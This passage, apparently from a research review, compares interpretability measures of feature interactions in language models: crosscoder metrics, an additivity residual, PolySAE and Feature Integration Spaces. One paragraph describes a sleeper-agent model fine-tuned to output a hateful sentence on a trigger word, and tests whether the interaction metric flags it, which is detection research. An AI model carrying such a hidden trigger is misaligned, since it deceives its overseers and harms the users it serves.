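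The paper then measured how much of the model's performance remained after removing features at each neuron in the second layer. Keeping only the dominant feature preserved 10% of the complete reconstruction's performance in the ordinary crosscoder and 63% in one trained with a moderate penalty. This shows that the penalty concentrates each neuron's input in one feature, but it doesn't measure how much the features interact, because removing the others also removes their main effects. A neuron that only added up 20 equal contributions would do just as badly with one of them.

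The paper also computed Shapley-Taylor scores for the neurons' actual outputs, with the bias included, and these are better evidence. The penalty shifted the output from pair scores to single-feature scores, so it did reduce non-additivity. It did so because the metric is an upper limit. If the other features contribute little to a neuron's input, their interactions with the dominant feature must also be small.

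The pairs with the highest values in the penalised crosscoder included features for "liked" and "loved", and features for commas at two points in a story. Features this similar may well push the same neurons in the same direction, in which case a ReLU can be perfectly additive, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that two features interact. The same caution applies to the clusters of features described earlier. GPT-4o matched features to clusters with accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so features within clusters do share meanings, but they could share both neurons and meanings without interacting.

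The last experiment used a "sleeper agent", a copy of the model fine-tuned to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a trigger word appears. The metric was higher on the trigger and on one token of the hateful sentence than on most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger. The metric could therefore help detect hidden behaviour. But it would also be high on a token that activates some features unusually strongly, even if those features acted additively. Comparing the metric with the total contribution of all features on each token would help show whether the high values come from interactions or from strong activations.

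### A fraction and an amount

The two measures differ in what they leave out:

| | SAE Additivity Residual | Crosscoder interaction metric |
|---|---|---|
| Where it measures the effect | The model's output | One neuron |
| What it reports | Fraction of the output's variance | Limit on a change, relative to the typical activation |
| Main effects | Only in the denominator | Those of non-dominant features count as interaction |
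| If every effect doubles | Unchanged | Doubles |

The residual can be high even when features barely affect the output, as may have happened with steering. The metric is absolute, but it can be high when features have strong effects that simply add up, so it is not an absolute version of the residual. Multiplying SAR₁ by the variance of g would give that version, which is the interaction variance in squared units of the output. Ma and colleagues already compute both factors for every prompt, so they could report it without extra runs.

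The crosscoder paper's normalised quantities are not interaction shares either. If two features contribute 10 and 1 to one neuron and 0.1 each to another, the dominant feature's share is 91% for the first neuron and 50% for the second. By that measure, the second neuron depends more on combinations of features, but the metric is higher for the first, at 1 compared with 0.1.

### Pairs in the activation itself

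Both measures assume that features add up in the activation and look for interactions further on. An activation might also contain a part that appears only when two features are active together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the example of "Starbucks", whose meaning is more than "star" plus "coffee". An ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for it. PolySAE instead adds products of feature strengths to the reconstruction:

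activation ≈ constant + Σ zᵢaᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + terms for triples

There are too many pairs of features to learn a separate direction bᵢⱼ for each, so the method builds every direction from the same 64 or 128 components.

Adding these terms did not make reconstructions more accurate. Across 12 combinations of language model and SAE type, the error was slightly higher in seven, lower in three and unchanged in two. PolySAE can reproduce an ordinary SAE by setting the extra terms to zero, so one would expect a clear improvement if products of this kind made up much of the activation. Individual features became more informative, with single-feature classifiers improving by about 8 percentage points on average, but this does not measure the interactions.

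Koromilas and colleagues also found that the strength of a pair term barely correlates with how often the two features are active together (0.06), whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE features correlates strongly with it (0.82). They conclude that the terms capture meaning rather than mere co-occurrence. The comparison is uneven, because they calculate the covariance from the activations but the strength only from the decoder's weights. A pair contributes zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ to a reconstruction, so even a pair with a large bᵢⱼ contributes nothing unless both features are active.

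GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs for how well they matched a combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9. Ratings of randomly chosen pairs would be needed to tell how many of these matches arise by chance. In a steering test on GPT-2, PolySAE's directions made the intended word more likely than an ordinary SAE's did for 21 of 27 concepts. For example, steering towards "Canada" and "oil" produced the name of the Keystone XL pipeline. But the test added only the two single-feature directions and left out the pair term bᵢⱼ, so it did not measure the effect of the learned interactions.

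*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) measures how much products of features add to a linear sum of them. Claflin trained a second model to predict an SAE's reconstruction error from the SAE's features, using both a linear part and products of pairs. On a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, this reduced the error by 23%, but the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction. In a version that trained everything together, the linear part alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, and the products alone reduced it by 8.6%. Using both reduced it by 51.9%, one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

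Claflin then used another SAE to split the product part into "integration features", and examined one that responded strongly to differences in formality and emotion. Fixing this feature at several values changed the logits of four groups of words in a 2×2 factorial design (formal or casual, emotional or neutral). The interaction between formality and emotion was statistically significant (p = 0.027). Changing the linear part instead produced no such interaction.

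The result shows that the feature's effect on a word is not the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect. But the experiment changed only one feature, and formality and emotion were properties of the output words, so it does not show that two features inside the model interact. Testing for that would require changing the model's formality and emotion features separately and together, and computing the mixed difference of the output.
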